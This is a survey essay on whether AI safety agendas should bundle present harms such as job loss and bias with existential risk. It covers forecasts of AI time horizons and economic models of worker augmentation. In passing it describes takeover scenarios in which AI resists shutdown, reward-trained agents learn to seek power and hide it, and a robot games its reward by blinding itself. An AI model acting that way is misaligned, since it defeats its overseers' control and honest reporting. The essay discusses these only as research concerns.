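# Near-term AI harms and existential risk in AI safety agendas

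## Present AI harms, existential risk and what it means to bundle them

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and some of the researchers who build it think it could one day kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. For years, largely different people worried about these two problems. A safety agenda is a published list of problems that a group proposes to work on to make AI safe. Some agendas now list unemployment, inequality and the design of AI that helps workers alongside the prevention of human extinction. "Bundling" means placing the two sets of concerns in one agenda, organisation, budget or campaign.

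A near-term harm is damage that AI already does or looks likely to do soon, such as job loss, bias or fraud. For example, an employer might rank job applications using software trained on the firm's past hiring decisions. If the firm mostly hired men, the software could rank a qualified woman too low to get an interview, and she may never find out why.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and it includes permanent loss of control to AI. In one hypothetical scenario, a company hands its AI research over to AI systems, each generation builds a better one faster than the staff can check, and the resulting systems pursue goals nobody chose and resist being shut down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a version of this as the nightmare among the routes to catastrophe that AI researchers discuss.

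### Two research communities

The AI ethics research community focuses on injustice and present harm, while AI safety focuses on the failures and dangers of increasingly capable systems. Much AI safety work concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, and alignment research to mid-twentieth-century control theory. It adds that alignment research now draws many of its members from a community that wants to reduce existential risk.

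A long-running dispute between people focused on present AI harms and those focused on existential risk intensified in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected the harm AI companies were already causing. A one-sentence statement on extinction risk, whose signatories included the heads of leading AI companies, prolonged the dispute that May.

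Bristow and colleagues find one large factual disagreement underlying the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. People in AI safety generally think that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while people in AI ethics generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. The two communities also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, and ethics researchers tend to put the people who carry the heaviest burdens first. But both want strong regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. Describing them as two opposed camps also oversimplifies, since the groups overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people who belong to neither.

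### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

The usual names for the two sets of concerns can mislead. "Near-term" suggests that bias and inequality will soon pass, though they will probably persist for the foreseeable future, and Bristow and colleagues add that the word can make the people who study them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" makes the people who use it sound farsighted, and it may be wrong if uncontrolled AI could do serious damage within a decade. "Ethics" and "safety" don't separate the concerns well either, because concern for future generations is an ethical position and biased police software is a safety problem for the people it singles out.

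*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) gives the fullest analysis of the terms "near-term" and "long-term". It observes that researchers were using them to mean several things at once, sometimes within a single definition. One guide to AI policy careers defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI. A problem could easily meet both definitions.

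Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how this confusion spoils arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the dispute about dates hid the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom, which was over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything.

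In place of the two labels they propose four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether a researcher studies today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come at once or much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether the effects are well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether the researcher cares about effects of every size or gives priority to the very large ones.

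Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. People who say "near" or "long" might be referring to capabilities or to impacts. Certainty and extremity look more like motives, and they conflict because the largest possible effects tend to be the ones people understand least. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued for certainty by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Other motives are separate from all four. For example, someone who believes that the worst-off come first will probably study fairness whatever they think about the odds of catastrophe.

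Placing a real problem on these dimensions takes some guesswork, as Prunkl and Whittlestone admit. A reasonable attempt for four cases looks like this:

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hiring bias | Existing systems | Immediate for applicants; effects on inequality could last for decades | High | Serious for the people it hits; no direct threat to humanity's survival |
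| Mass unemployment | Existing systems in much wider use, or more capable ones | Years to decades | Disputed | Very large, but short of extinction |
| AI-assisted attack | Existing or somewhat more capable systems | Sudden, possibly soon | Fairly high for cyberattacks, lower for biological weapons | Anything from a local outage to mass death |
| Loss of control | Much more capable systems | Disputed, from within a year to never; permanent if it happens | Low | The highest |

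The old labels fit the first and last rows fairly well, which may be why they have survived, but they fit the rows in between poorly. An attack requires only a person with bad intentions and an AI system that follows instructions, so it can produce extreme results with present-day technology. Axios lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the crippling of infrastructure as a route to catastrophe separate from systems that deceive their overseers. Mass unemployment sits near the middle of almost every column, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that a two-way split had led researchers to neglect problems like this, which fall between the immediate and the very distant.

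They also worried about the lasting effects of current systems. If biased software shuts a group out of good jobs for long enough, the resulting inequality might be very hard to undo. This exposes a weakness in their scheme, because "impacts" covers both when an effect starts and how long it lasts. For example, hiring bias has already started and may persist for generations, while loss of control may never happen but would be permanent if it did.

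### The time gap has narrowed

Prunkl and Whittlestone's description of long-term issues as ones that tend to arise far in the future was fair in 2020 but no longer fits well, partly because AI has quickly taken on longer pieces of work.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by how long skilled people take, using a set of largely software tasks. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year.

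The figure matters to both sets of concerns. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days of a programmer's time, so it is relevant to programmers' jobs. It is also relevant to how soon AI could do AI research by itself, which is the first step in the loss-of-control scenario.

The pace of growth in METR's time horizons seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems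 and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

A more serious doubt is whether tidy tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. AI is also weak at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment and colleagues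 do see improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But this weakness matters a good deal for loss of control, because an AI that cannot tell a promising research question from a dull one will struggle to run a research programme alone.

Some people in senior AI safety roles think existential danger could come soon. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, and previously led alignment work at OpenAI and then was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit on 9 September 2026.

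He argues that once AI can do all of AI research, better AI means more and better researchers, and this loop might produce superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within months. He also argues that companies train their AI agents by rewarding them for results, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing whenever that earns more reward. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that these were his own beliefs and didn't come from a precise model.

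By November he sounded more worried. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview he gave as a private citizen, he described the risk of AI takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". That wording is loose enough to almost cover his earlier 4%, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that events had changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

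Others expect slower progress. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, his 20% covers a period of little more than two years, which is not the long term in any ordinary sense. If Christiano is right, loss of control could come before mass unemployment. These are all forecasts, however, and remain much less certain than biased hiring, which is happening now.

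### Four kinds of bundling

Present AI harms and existential risk involve the same companies and may arise in the same few years, which raises the question of whether they belong together. That question involves four separate decisions, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

A shared research agenda makes sense if the problems are causally connected. Economic harm could be an existential risk factor, a condition that does not itself end humanity but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. It could also be part of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that now gives people leverage over firms and states. Either way, a safety researcher would have good reason to study labour markets. The same reasoning could justify including human-complementary design, which means building AI to raise the value of human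 work and keep people in the process instead of replacing them. Such AI might protect wages and leave more people able to notice when a system misbehaves. Whether any of these connections exists is an empirical question.

Even if the connections are real, it doesn't follow that one organisation should do all the work. A labour economist and a specialist in model internals may need each other's results without needing to work in the same organisation. The two communities have separate norms and, as Bristow and colleagues point out, often talk past each other. Co-authorship data also show a wide gap between the fields. A joint organisation might narrow that gap or just bring the disagreement inside. Both arrangements existed in 2020. Prunkl and Whittlestone described the AI Now Institute as focused squarely on the immediate effects of current systems, while the Centre for the Future of Intelligence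 at Cambridge covered much more of the field.

Budget decisions involve neglectedness, or how little people already spend on a problem, which affects how much additional money or labour achieves. A funder might accept that mass unemployment makes catastrophe more likely and still give every grant to technical safety research, because governments already fund labour policy and far fewer people fund alignment. Conversely, a funder who cannot decide how to weigh people alive today against future generations might split the money between two problems with no causal connection.

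People can campaign together even if they want the same thing for different reasons. Axios observes that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation. A person with a rising electricity bill and a person who expects superintelligence next year could both support a limit on new data centres, for unrelated reasons. But their concerns would compete for public attention. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, or the reverse. Critics of the 2023 letter made a version of this claim. If they were right, that would be a reason to campaign differently, and perhaps to fund differently, but not a reason for an economist to stop studying whether job loss weakens human control over AI.

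## How economic effects came into AI safety research agendas

People have included economic effects in AI safety agendas since 2015, but for different reasons. One is the shared goal of making AI benefit society, which mass unemployment and uncontrolled AI would both undermine. Another is shared methods, because economists and AI researchers face some of the same technical problems. A third is that economic disruption makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Each reason supports including different economic questions.

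### Economists at the founding conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists and lawyers to San Juan for a long weekend. The programme, printed in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had four themes: law, economics, the creation of human-level AI, and AI's long-term future. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, sat on the scientific committee with the founders of the AI company DeepMind. On Saturday evening the participants discussed how to get the economic benefits of AI without harming the labour market. On Sunday evening Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and others discussed whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction.

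Some of these people already knew each other's work. Michael Osborne spoke in the economics session. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Bostrom directed, Osborne presented research with Carl Frey on automation and employment. That research came out of a programme the institute shared with the Oxford Martin School, so people in one Oxford network were studying both superintelligence and job loss before any safety agenda combined them.

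More than 8,000 people then signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", in fields from economics and law to computer security. People who agreed on little else could support this broad goal. The signatories included Brynjolfsson, Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, who publicly attacked Bostrom's case the following year. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction.

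### Economics in the short-term half only

The letter came with a longer document under the same title, which gave examples of the research its supporters wanted. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, divided these examples into short-term and long-term priorities. Economics opens the short-term half, with four items:

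- Labour market forecasting: which jobs AI will automate and in what order, what this will do to wages, and whether the losses will fall unevenly by race, class and gender.
- Other market disruptions: which markets, such as finance and insurance, AI could upset by predicting how people behave.
- Policy for adverse effects: the pros and cons of apprenticeships, education reform, a basic income, and changes to taxes and minimum wages.
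- Economic measures: whether figures such as GDP per person will still capture the gains and losses in a heavily automated economy.

The policy item extends to a society in which most people live without wages, a distant prospect by most standards. Russell and colleagues point out that ancient aristocrats did not need to work and that many citizens of Qatar do not today, and they ask what allows such groups to flourish. They add that unemployment differs from leisure and is closely linked to unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation. "Short-term" here seems to mean only that the question doesn't depend on superhuman AI, which is the kind of ambiguity Prunkl and Whittlestone later criticized.

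The rest of the short-term half covers law and ethics, and then what Russell and colleagues call robustness, or making sure that AI systems behave as intended. They split robustness into verification, validity, security and control. All four return in the long-term half, adapted to much more capable AI:

| Topic | Short-term version | Long-term version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements | Self-driving cars with mathematically checked software | Systems that rewrite themselves many times over |
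| Validity: making sure that meeting the requirements has no unwanted results | A robot vacuum that dumps out dirt so it can collect it again | Powerful systems that manipulate their own reward signal |
| Security: preventing manipulation | Outside attackers who exploit bugs | "Containers" for systems that might themselves be the attacker |
| Control: keeping people able to intervene | Handing the steering back to a driver | Systems that would otherwise avoid being shut down |
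| Law and ethics | Liability, privacy, autonomous weapons | No entry |
| Economic effects | The four items above | No entry |

Economics does not reappear among the long-term priorities. They omit even the largest economic effect anyone could expect from AI, a world in which machines do nearly all work better than people. Russell and colleagues also do not claim that job loss could contribute to loss of control. They include economics because of the shared goal, and removing it would not affect the long-term half.

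One short-term item looks like a precursor to human-complementary design. Under the heading of control, Russell and colleagues suggest research on how to divide tasks within human-computer teams so that a person takes over when necessary and human judgement is used for the decisions where it is most valuable. Their examples are vehicles and weapons. Their motive is control, and they do not discuss how this division of labour would affect wages.

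The long-term half needed a further argument, because in 2015 nobody could show that very capable AI was coming. Russell and colleagues compared the research to home insurance. People insure a house without expecting it to burn down, and likewise a "non-negligible" chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks was enough to justify a modest research budget. They warned against confidently dismissing that possibility, citing Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

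The argument is sound but incomplete. Research is worth its cost *C* if *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of a disaster, *r* is the share of the risk that the research removes, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that *p* and *r* are both 1% and the loss equals a year of world output, or roughly $100 trillion. Spending up to $10 billion would then be worthwhile. But the comparison with insurance doesn't help us estimate *r*, because an insurer pays out when the house burns, whereas a research programme can fail or solve the wrong problem. The argument also doesn't help us choose between research on very capable AI and research on unemployment, since it considers only one of them.

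Little of the first grant money was for studying economic effects. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 projects that were to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Michael Webb of Stanford was to get $76,318 to study the economics of automation, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University was to get $69,000 for a one-day summit on the future of work. These two grants made up about 2% of the money, while Bostrom's planned centre for long-term AI policy was to get $1.5 million.

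Webb's project addressed a hard problem. According to Future of Life Institute's *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy*, an automated economy might have to support a jobless majority by taxing the people who still work. But technological progress would depend on those workers' effort, which higher taxes generally reduce.

### Narrowing safety to accidents

In 2016 a group of researchers mostly from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley took a much narrower approach. The group included Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote only about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

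- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people can check its decisions only occasionally, and it has to learn from those few checks which stray objects somebody might want back.
- Safe exploration: it should try new ways of mopping, but never a wet mop in an electrical socket.
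- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Under this definition, an accident happens when a system does something its designers didn't want. Job loss doesn't fit, because a translation program that puts translators out of work may be doing what its designers wanted.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on economics, and they listed predicting the economic consequences of AI among several related problems. They left it out of their own agenda because they wanted problems that were ready for experiments. For much the same reason, they set aside superintelligence, which they thought could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. They expected research on ordinary accidents to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Their agenda therefore connected present and future systems but left out unemployment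 and any direct discussion of extinction.

They did, however, borrow from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, to address distributional shift. Suppose a system predicts an outcome *y* from measurements *x* using the equation *y* = *w*·*x* + *v*, where *w* is a set of fixed weights and *v* is everything the measurements miss. Many methods assume a full description of how *v* behaves, and they can perform very poorly if that description is wrong. An econometrician may assume only that *v* averages zero for every value of *x*, which is enough to recover *w*. The recovered weights still give the smallest average squared error when the mix of *x* changes, as it would if the robot moved to the factory, provided the equation still holds.

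This is an early example of the shared-methods reason. Amodei and colleagues were unsure whether such simple techniques could scale to modern machine learning. Even if they do, they give safety researchers a reason to read econometrics but not to study unemployment.

### Unemployment as a step towards extinction

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical agenda that discussed extinction at length. They reviewed five, including the 2015 priorities and *Concrete Problems*, and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them, so those agendas could hardly have described job loss as a cause of extinction. Their own agenda has 29 research directions, which they chose for their potential to help humanity survive.

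They make three claims about how present-day problems relate to existential safety:

- Present-day AI poses no existential risk, because its abilities and uses are too limited.
- Present-day safety problems could still be relevant, because a solution that protects people from self-driving cars, for example, might also work on more powerful systems.
- Present-day ethical problems such as fairness and accountability could become relevant too. If AI comes to affect the whole world, governing it badly could endanger everyone, much as badly governed institutions can endanger the public now.

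The claim that present-day AI poses no existential risk was about the systems of 2020. It is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2026 estimates, which put the risk of losing control within a year at 4% or more. The other two claims are about what could happen, and Critch and Krueger do not estimate how often solving a present problem will help with a later one.

They also warn that a safety method that works on present-day AI but fails on more powerful AI could give people a false sense of security. Their example is switching a machine off when it malfunctions. This is fine for many simple machines, but a government may find it politically impossible to switch off a system that runs food distribution, and a capable enough system might act to stop anyone from trying. A company that had relied on the off switch for years could then trust it too much and release something dangerous. This is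 a problem for the argument that all work on present harms is also work on existential risk. Some of it will be, but some will make no difference and some could increase the risk.

ARCHES, by Critch and Krueger, lists the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that make an AI disaster more likely, because an economy that could run without people would leave them with nothing to bargain with. Critch and Krueger say that mass unemployment alone would not threaten human survival. They present the danger as a scenario and do not assign it a probability.

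This causal reason covers fewer economic effects than a shared goal does. Russell and colleagues cared about unemployment partly because it makes people miserable. ARCHES counts it only if it makes extinction more likely, although Critch and Krueger stress that leaving out other social problems is not a judgement of their importance. The difference could affect which policies researchers study. A basic income would relieve much of the poverty that automation might cause, so anyone who wants AI to be beneficial has a good reason to study it. But people living on it would have influence only as buyers and voters, not as workers, and whoever paid it might be able to stop. The causal argument therefore supports a basic income less clearly than it supports keeping people in work that matters.

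The last of the 29 research directions concerns what that work might be. Critch and Krueger imagine Alice, who owns a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she pays one to handle her layout, then her headlines, and eventually the writing. Nobody forces her out of the job, but at each step it makes sense for her to hand over more of the work.

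Critch and Krueger turn this into a question in game theory. Two players each submit a computer program to act for them. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player wants to replace her own after seeing the other's. If one program is a model of a person, the pair is in equilibrium, and the model accurately predicts how that person would behave, there is some assurance that the person will keep the role. People start at a disadvantage because they are slow, may make worse decisions, and have minds that cannot be inspected as a program can. The only sure example Critch and Krueger offer is a trivial one, a game that rewards players for being human. They leave open whether there are others, and the answer would matter as much to labour economists as to people worried about extinction.

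### Job forecasts as a machine-learning problem

By 2025 some researchers wanted labour to be a central part of AI safety. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argued that the field concentrates on misuse and existential risk and gives too little attention to livelihoods. They cited a study which found that, after ChatGPT's release, online job posts for easily automated work, such as writing and coding, fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work.

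Hazra and colleagues mention a causal link, citing research on gradual disempowerment, but their argument does not depend on it. They recommend support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI, and better detection of AI-generated content. These measures would make sense even if extinction were impossible. The fall in job posts is good evidence that freelancers lost opportunities, but weak evidence on whether people are losing control of AI. As in 2015, the main reason for including economic effects in AI safety is the shared goal.

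A newer argument rests mainly on shared methods. In *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yong Suk Lee of the University of Notre Dame calls predicting AI's effect on labour a core machine-learning problem. Lee counts Hazra and colleagues among those who treat labour as a matter of ethics, safety or governance, and wants to treat it as a scientific question as well.

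Job forecasts are difficult for reasons familiar to machine-learning researchers. Patterns in past employment data may stop holding once AI can do new tasks, just as what a cleaning robot learns in an office may not work on a factory floor. Causes also run in both directions, since AI can reduce the demand for workers and a shortage of workers can lead firms to buy AI. A firm may also never use AI for a task that AI can do. Economists have studied these difficulties for decades under names such as structural breaks and reverse causality.

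Lee proposes forecasting competitions in which labour specialists choose the targets, such as employment in each occupation, and teams compete to predict them. One suggested scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If clerical jobs did not fall, a forecaster who had given a 90% chance that they would fall would score 0.81, while one who had given a 60% chance would score 0.36. The rule penalises confident mistakes heavily, which seems useful because so many forecasts in this debate are confident.

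Lee also suggests using language models to simulate workers and firms under conditions that have not happened yet. One earlier project simulated the labour-force participation of 8.4 million people in New York City and checked the totals against official statistics. Lee warns that simulated people may reflect the model's biases more than the population's behaviour.

Lee argues that forecasting AI's effects on jobs takes both economics and machine learning, in reply to the objection that this work belongs in economics. Economists are good at estimating how much one thing affects another, while machine learning is good at predicting outcomes, and the forecast arguably depends more on the economists' knowledge. But their estimates come from existing jobs and institutions, so they become hard to extend when the tasks themselves change. Lee concedes that machine learning also learns from past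 data and has its own limits in unfamiliar conditions. This is a large concession, because people most want to foresee sharp breaks with the past. Lee offers no test in which machine learning predicts AI's effects on employment better than economists do.

Lee's argument doesn't depend on existential risk, so people on either side of the dispute can easily accept it, but it is a weak reason to put labour on a safety agenda. A technique that shows forecasters when their old data no longer apply might also help an AI system detect when a task is beyond its abilities. Safety researchers would want that technique, but they would have much less use for the job forecast itself unless job losses also meant a loss of human control.

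## Designing AI to complement workers instead of replacing them

If job losses weaken human control over AI, one remedy is to build AI that makes human work more valuable. Whether an AI system does this depends on prices, customers and competitors as well as the technology, so a designer who sets out to help workers may still put some of them out of a job.

### Tasks, substitutes and complements

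Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse. AI can help her draft discharge instructions, and it might record patients' vital signs without her. It can't bathe a patient. It may also create new tasks for her, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients.

AI is a substitute for a worker if cheaper AI reduces the demand for her labour, and a complement if cheaper AI increases it. One system can be both. Software that records vital signs replaces the nurse in that task, but if the time saved lets the hospital treat more patients, the hospital will need more people for the tasks AI can't do.

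Higher output per worker has two opposing effects on employment. The firm needs fewer people to make the same amount, but each unit costs less to make, and if the firm lowers its price, customers will buy more. Brynjolfsson points out in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

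An example shows how much depends on *e*. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and AI multiplies each worker's output by *g*. Wages are fixed, labour is the only cost, and prices follow costs.

1. Each unit takes 1/*g* as much labour as before, so its price falls to 1/*g* of the old price.
2. Customers buy *g^e* times as much.
3. Each worker makes *g* times as much, so the firm needs *g^e* / *g*, or *g^(e−1)*, times as many workers.

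If AI raises output per worker by half, *g* is 1.5 and the price falls by a third:

| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Units sold, from 100 | Workers, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 | 82 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 150 |

The AI system is the same in all three rows. Its designer may have wanted to "augment" workers, or make them better at their jobs, but that intention doesn't determine whether the firm ends up employing 82 workers or 150. If the firm kept its old price and sold no more than before, it would need only 67.

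The example also makes the effect on jobs look better than it would be at most firms, because they have costs other than labour. If labour were only half of the cost and the other half stayed the same per unit, the price would fall by a sixth instead of a third. Even with an elasticity of 2, the firm would then need 96 workers, slightly fewer than it started with.

### Klinova and Korinek's seven questions

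By 2021 some AI firms were marketing their products as augmenting workers. Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, warned that such products can still reduce employment and wages. In their example, AI raises each worker's hourly output by 10%. If the firm cannot sell more, it needs about 9% fewer workers. Whether it keeps its whole workforce depends on whether it cuts its price and whether the elasticity of demand is above or below 1.

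A single firm's workforce is only part of the effect. Katya Klinova, then at the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Anton Korinek, an economist then at the University of Virginia, wrote seven questions that AI developers could answer without training in economics. They tried them on two systems, customer-service chatbots and driverless vehicles that deliver groceries:

| Question | Chatbots | Grocery vehicles |
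|---|---|---|
| Whose work does the system replace, and where? | Support staff, many in the US, India and the Philippines | Delivery drivers in insecure gig work, and households that shop for themselves |
| Who gains work directly? | Engineers, sales and product staff, mostly graduates and probably fewer in number | Similar staff, plus "pickers" who assemble orders in shops |
| Do lower prices or better quality raise demand for the product and for workers? | Somewhat, across the company, but not much for support staff | More deliveries and pickers, but few extra groceries |
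| What happens to suppliers? | They sell less office space and equipment, unless the company grows | Little |
| What happens to competitors and other substitutes? | Rivals may lose sales and cut staff | People buy fewer cars and use less public transport |
| What happens to businesses that depend on the old process? | Little | Small vendors outside shops may lose some trade |
| How do wages adjust? | Down for less-skilled workers, up for AI engineers | Similar, but milder because drivers can become pickers |

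Klinova and Korinek expected chatbots to increase inequality, and thought the delivery vehicles would do less damage. The vehicles show that an intention to automate doesn't determine the effect on employment either. They automate driving completely, yet they could create paid work, because a household that used to collect its own groceries for free would now rely on a picker who earns a wage.

The questions show the direction of each effect but rarely its size, and Klinova and Korinek admit that the later ones involve a lot of guesswork. The questions also measure demand for labour, not job quality. If AI replaced one million good jobs with 3.5 million precarious ones at equal pay, that would count as a gain under the framework, though Klinova and Korinek say it would be hard to call it one. They still want developers to try to answer the questions. They compare job loss to pollution, a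 cost that a company imposes on other people and that market prices leave out.

### From one firm to the whole economy

Korinek has since joined Anthropic, where he helped build a model of the whole US economy up to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI that automates a task and AI that raises the productivity of the person who does it. In the model, only "cognitive" occupations, such as management, sales and office work, are exposed to AI.

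In the model, tasks are complements, so when one task becomes cheaper, the economy uses more of it, but less than proportionally. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. If AI assistance makes a worker 1.5 times as productive at a task, the task then needs 82% of the labour it used to, as in the first row of the illustrative example, and the rest has to move to other work.

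The model has three scenarios, to which Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities. The two rows on lost labour come from putting their 2030 values into their formula:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
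| Labour lost from an assisted task | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Labour lost from an automated task, after new tasks | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Assisting workers therefore displaces far fewer of them than automating their tasks, but it still displaces some. This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.5. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and a value above 1 would mean that the assisted tasks need more labour. Some of the economists who reviewed the model questioned whether the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

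Automation doesn't necessarily lower average pay in this model. The productivity gain is the same whether AI automates a task or assists with it, but who receives the gain can differ. If businesses could add computers and machines without driving up the cost of capital, average pay in the substantial scenario would be about 5.5% higher in 2030 than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume capital is scarcer, so its owners take more of the gain and pay is only 1.9% higher. Workers' share of income falls in both cases. People can therefore earn more while the economy depends on them less, which matters if the concern is control as well as living standards.

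### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could imitate a person. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who helped to plan the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, thinks that imitation has been a goal of AI research ever since and that it leads into a trap. As machines get better at imitating people, he argues, owners depend less on workers and can replace them more easily, and the workers then lose the economic and political power to demand anything better.

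The argument depends on who owns useful knowledge. No manager can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, so knowledge is spread among employees. They can't sell it outright, and the firm can't take it from them. Economists who study contracts have shown that control of an indispensable asset gives its owner bargaining power, and a worker's knowledge is such an asset. Once a company transfers that knowledge to a machine, the company can own, copy and concentrate it.

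Brynjolfsson doubts that taxing the machines' owners and redistributing the money would solve this, because the payments, like a basic income, could stop. He compares the problem to free trade. Economists had proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but in his account the winners used their new power to go back on the deal. The comparison gives a reason to doubt promises of future redistribution, though it can't show how voters would respond to much larger job losses.

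Brynjolfsson also argues that using AI to imitate people wastes the technology. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. He cites Amazon, which changed how people find and buy books instead of putting robot cashiers in bookshops.

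Some of his evidence is now dated. In 2022 he cited a study of 950 occupations, which found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in many jobs but all of the tasks in none. Many people who build AI now expect it to come close to doing all the tasks in a job. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI will be capable of at least four-fifths of their present work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expect this of their own jobs.

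### Proposals for pro-worker AI

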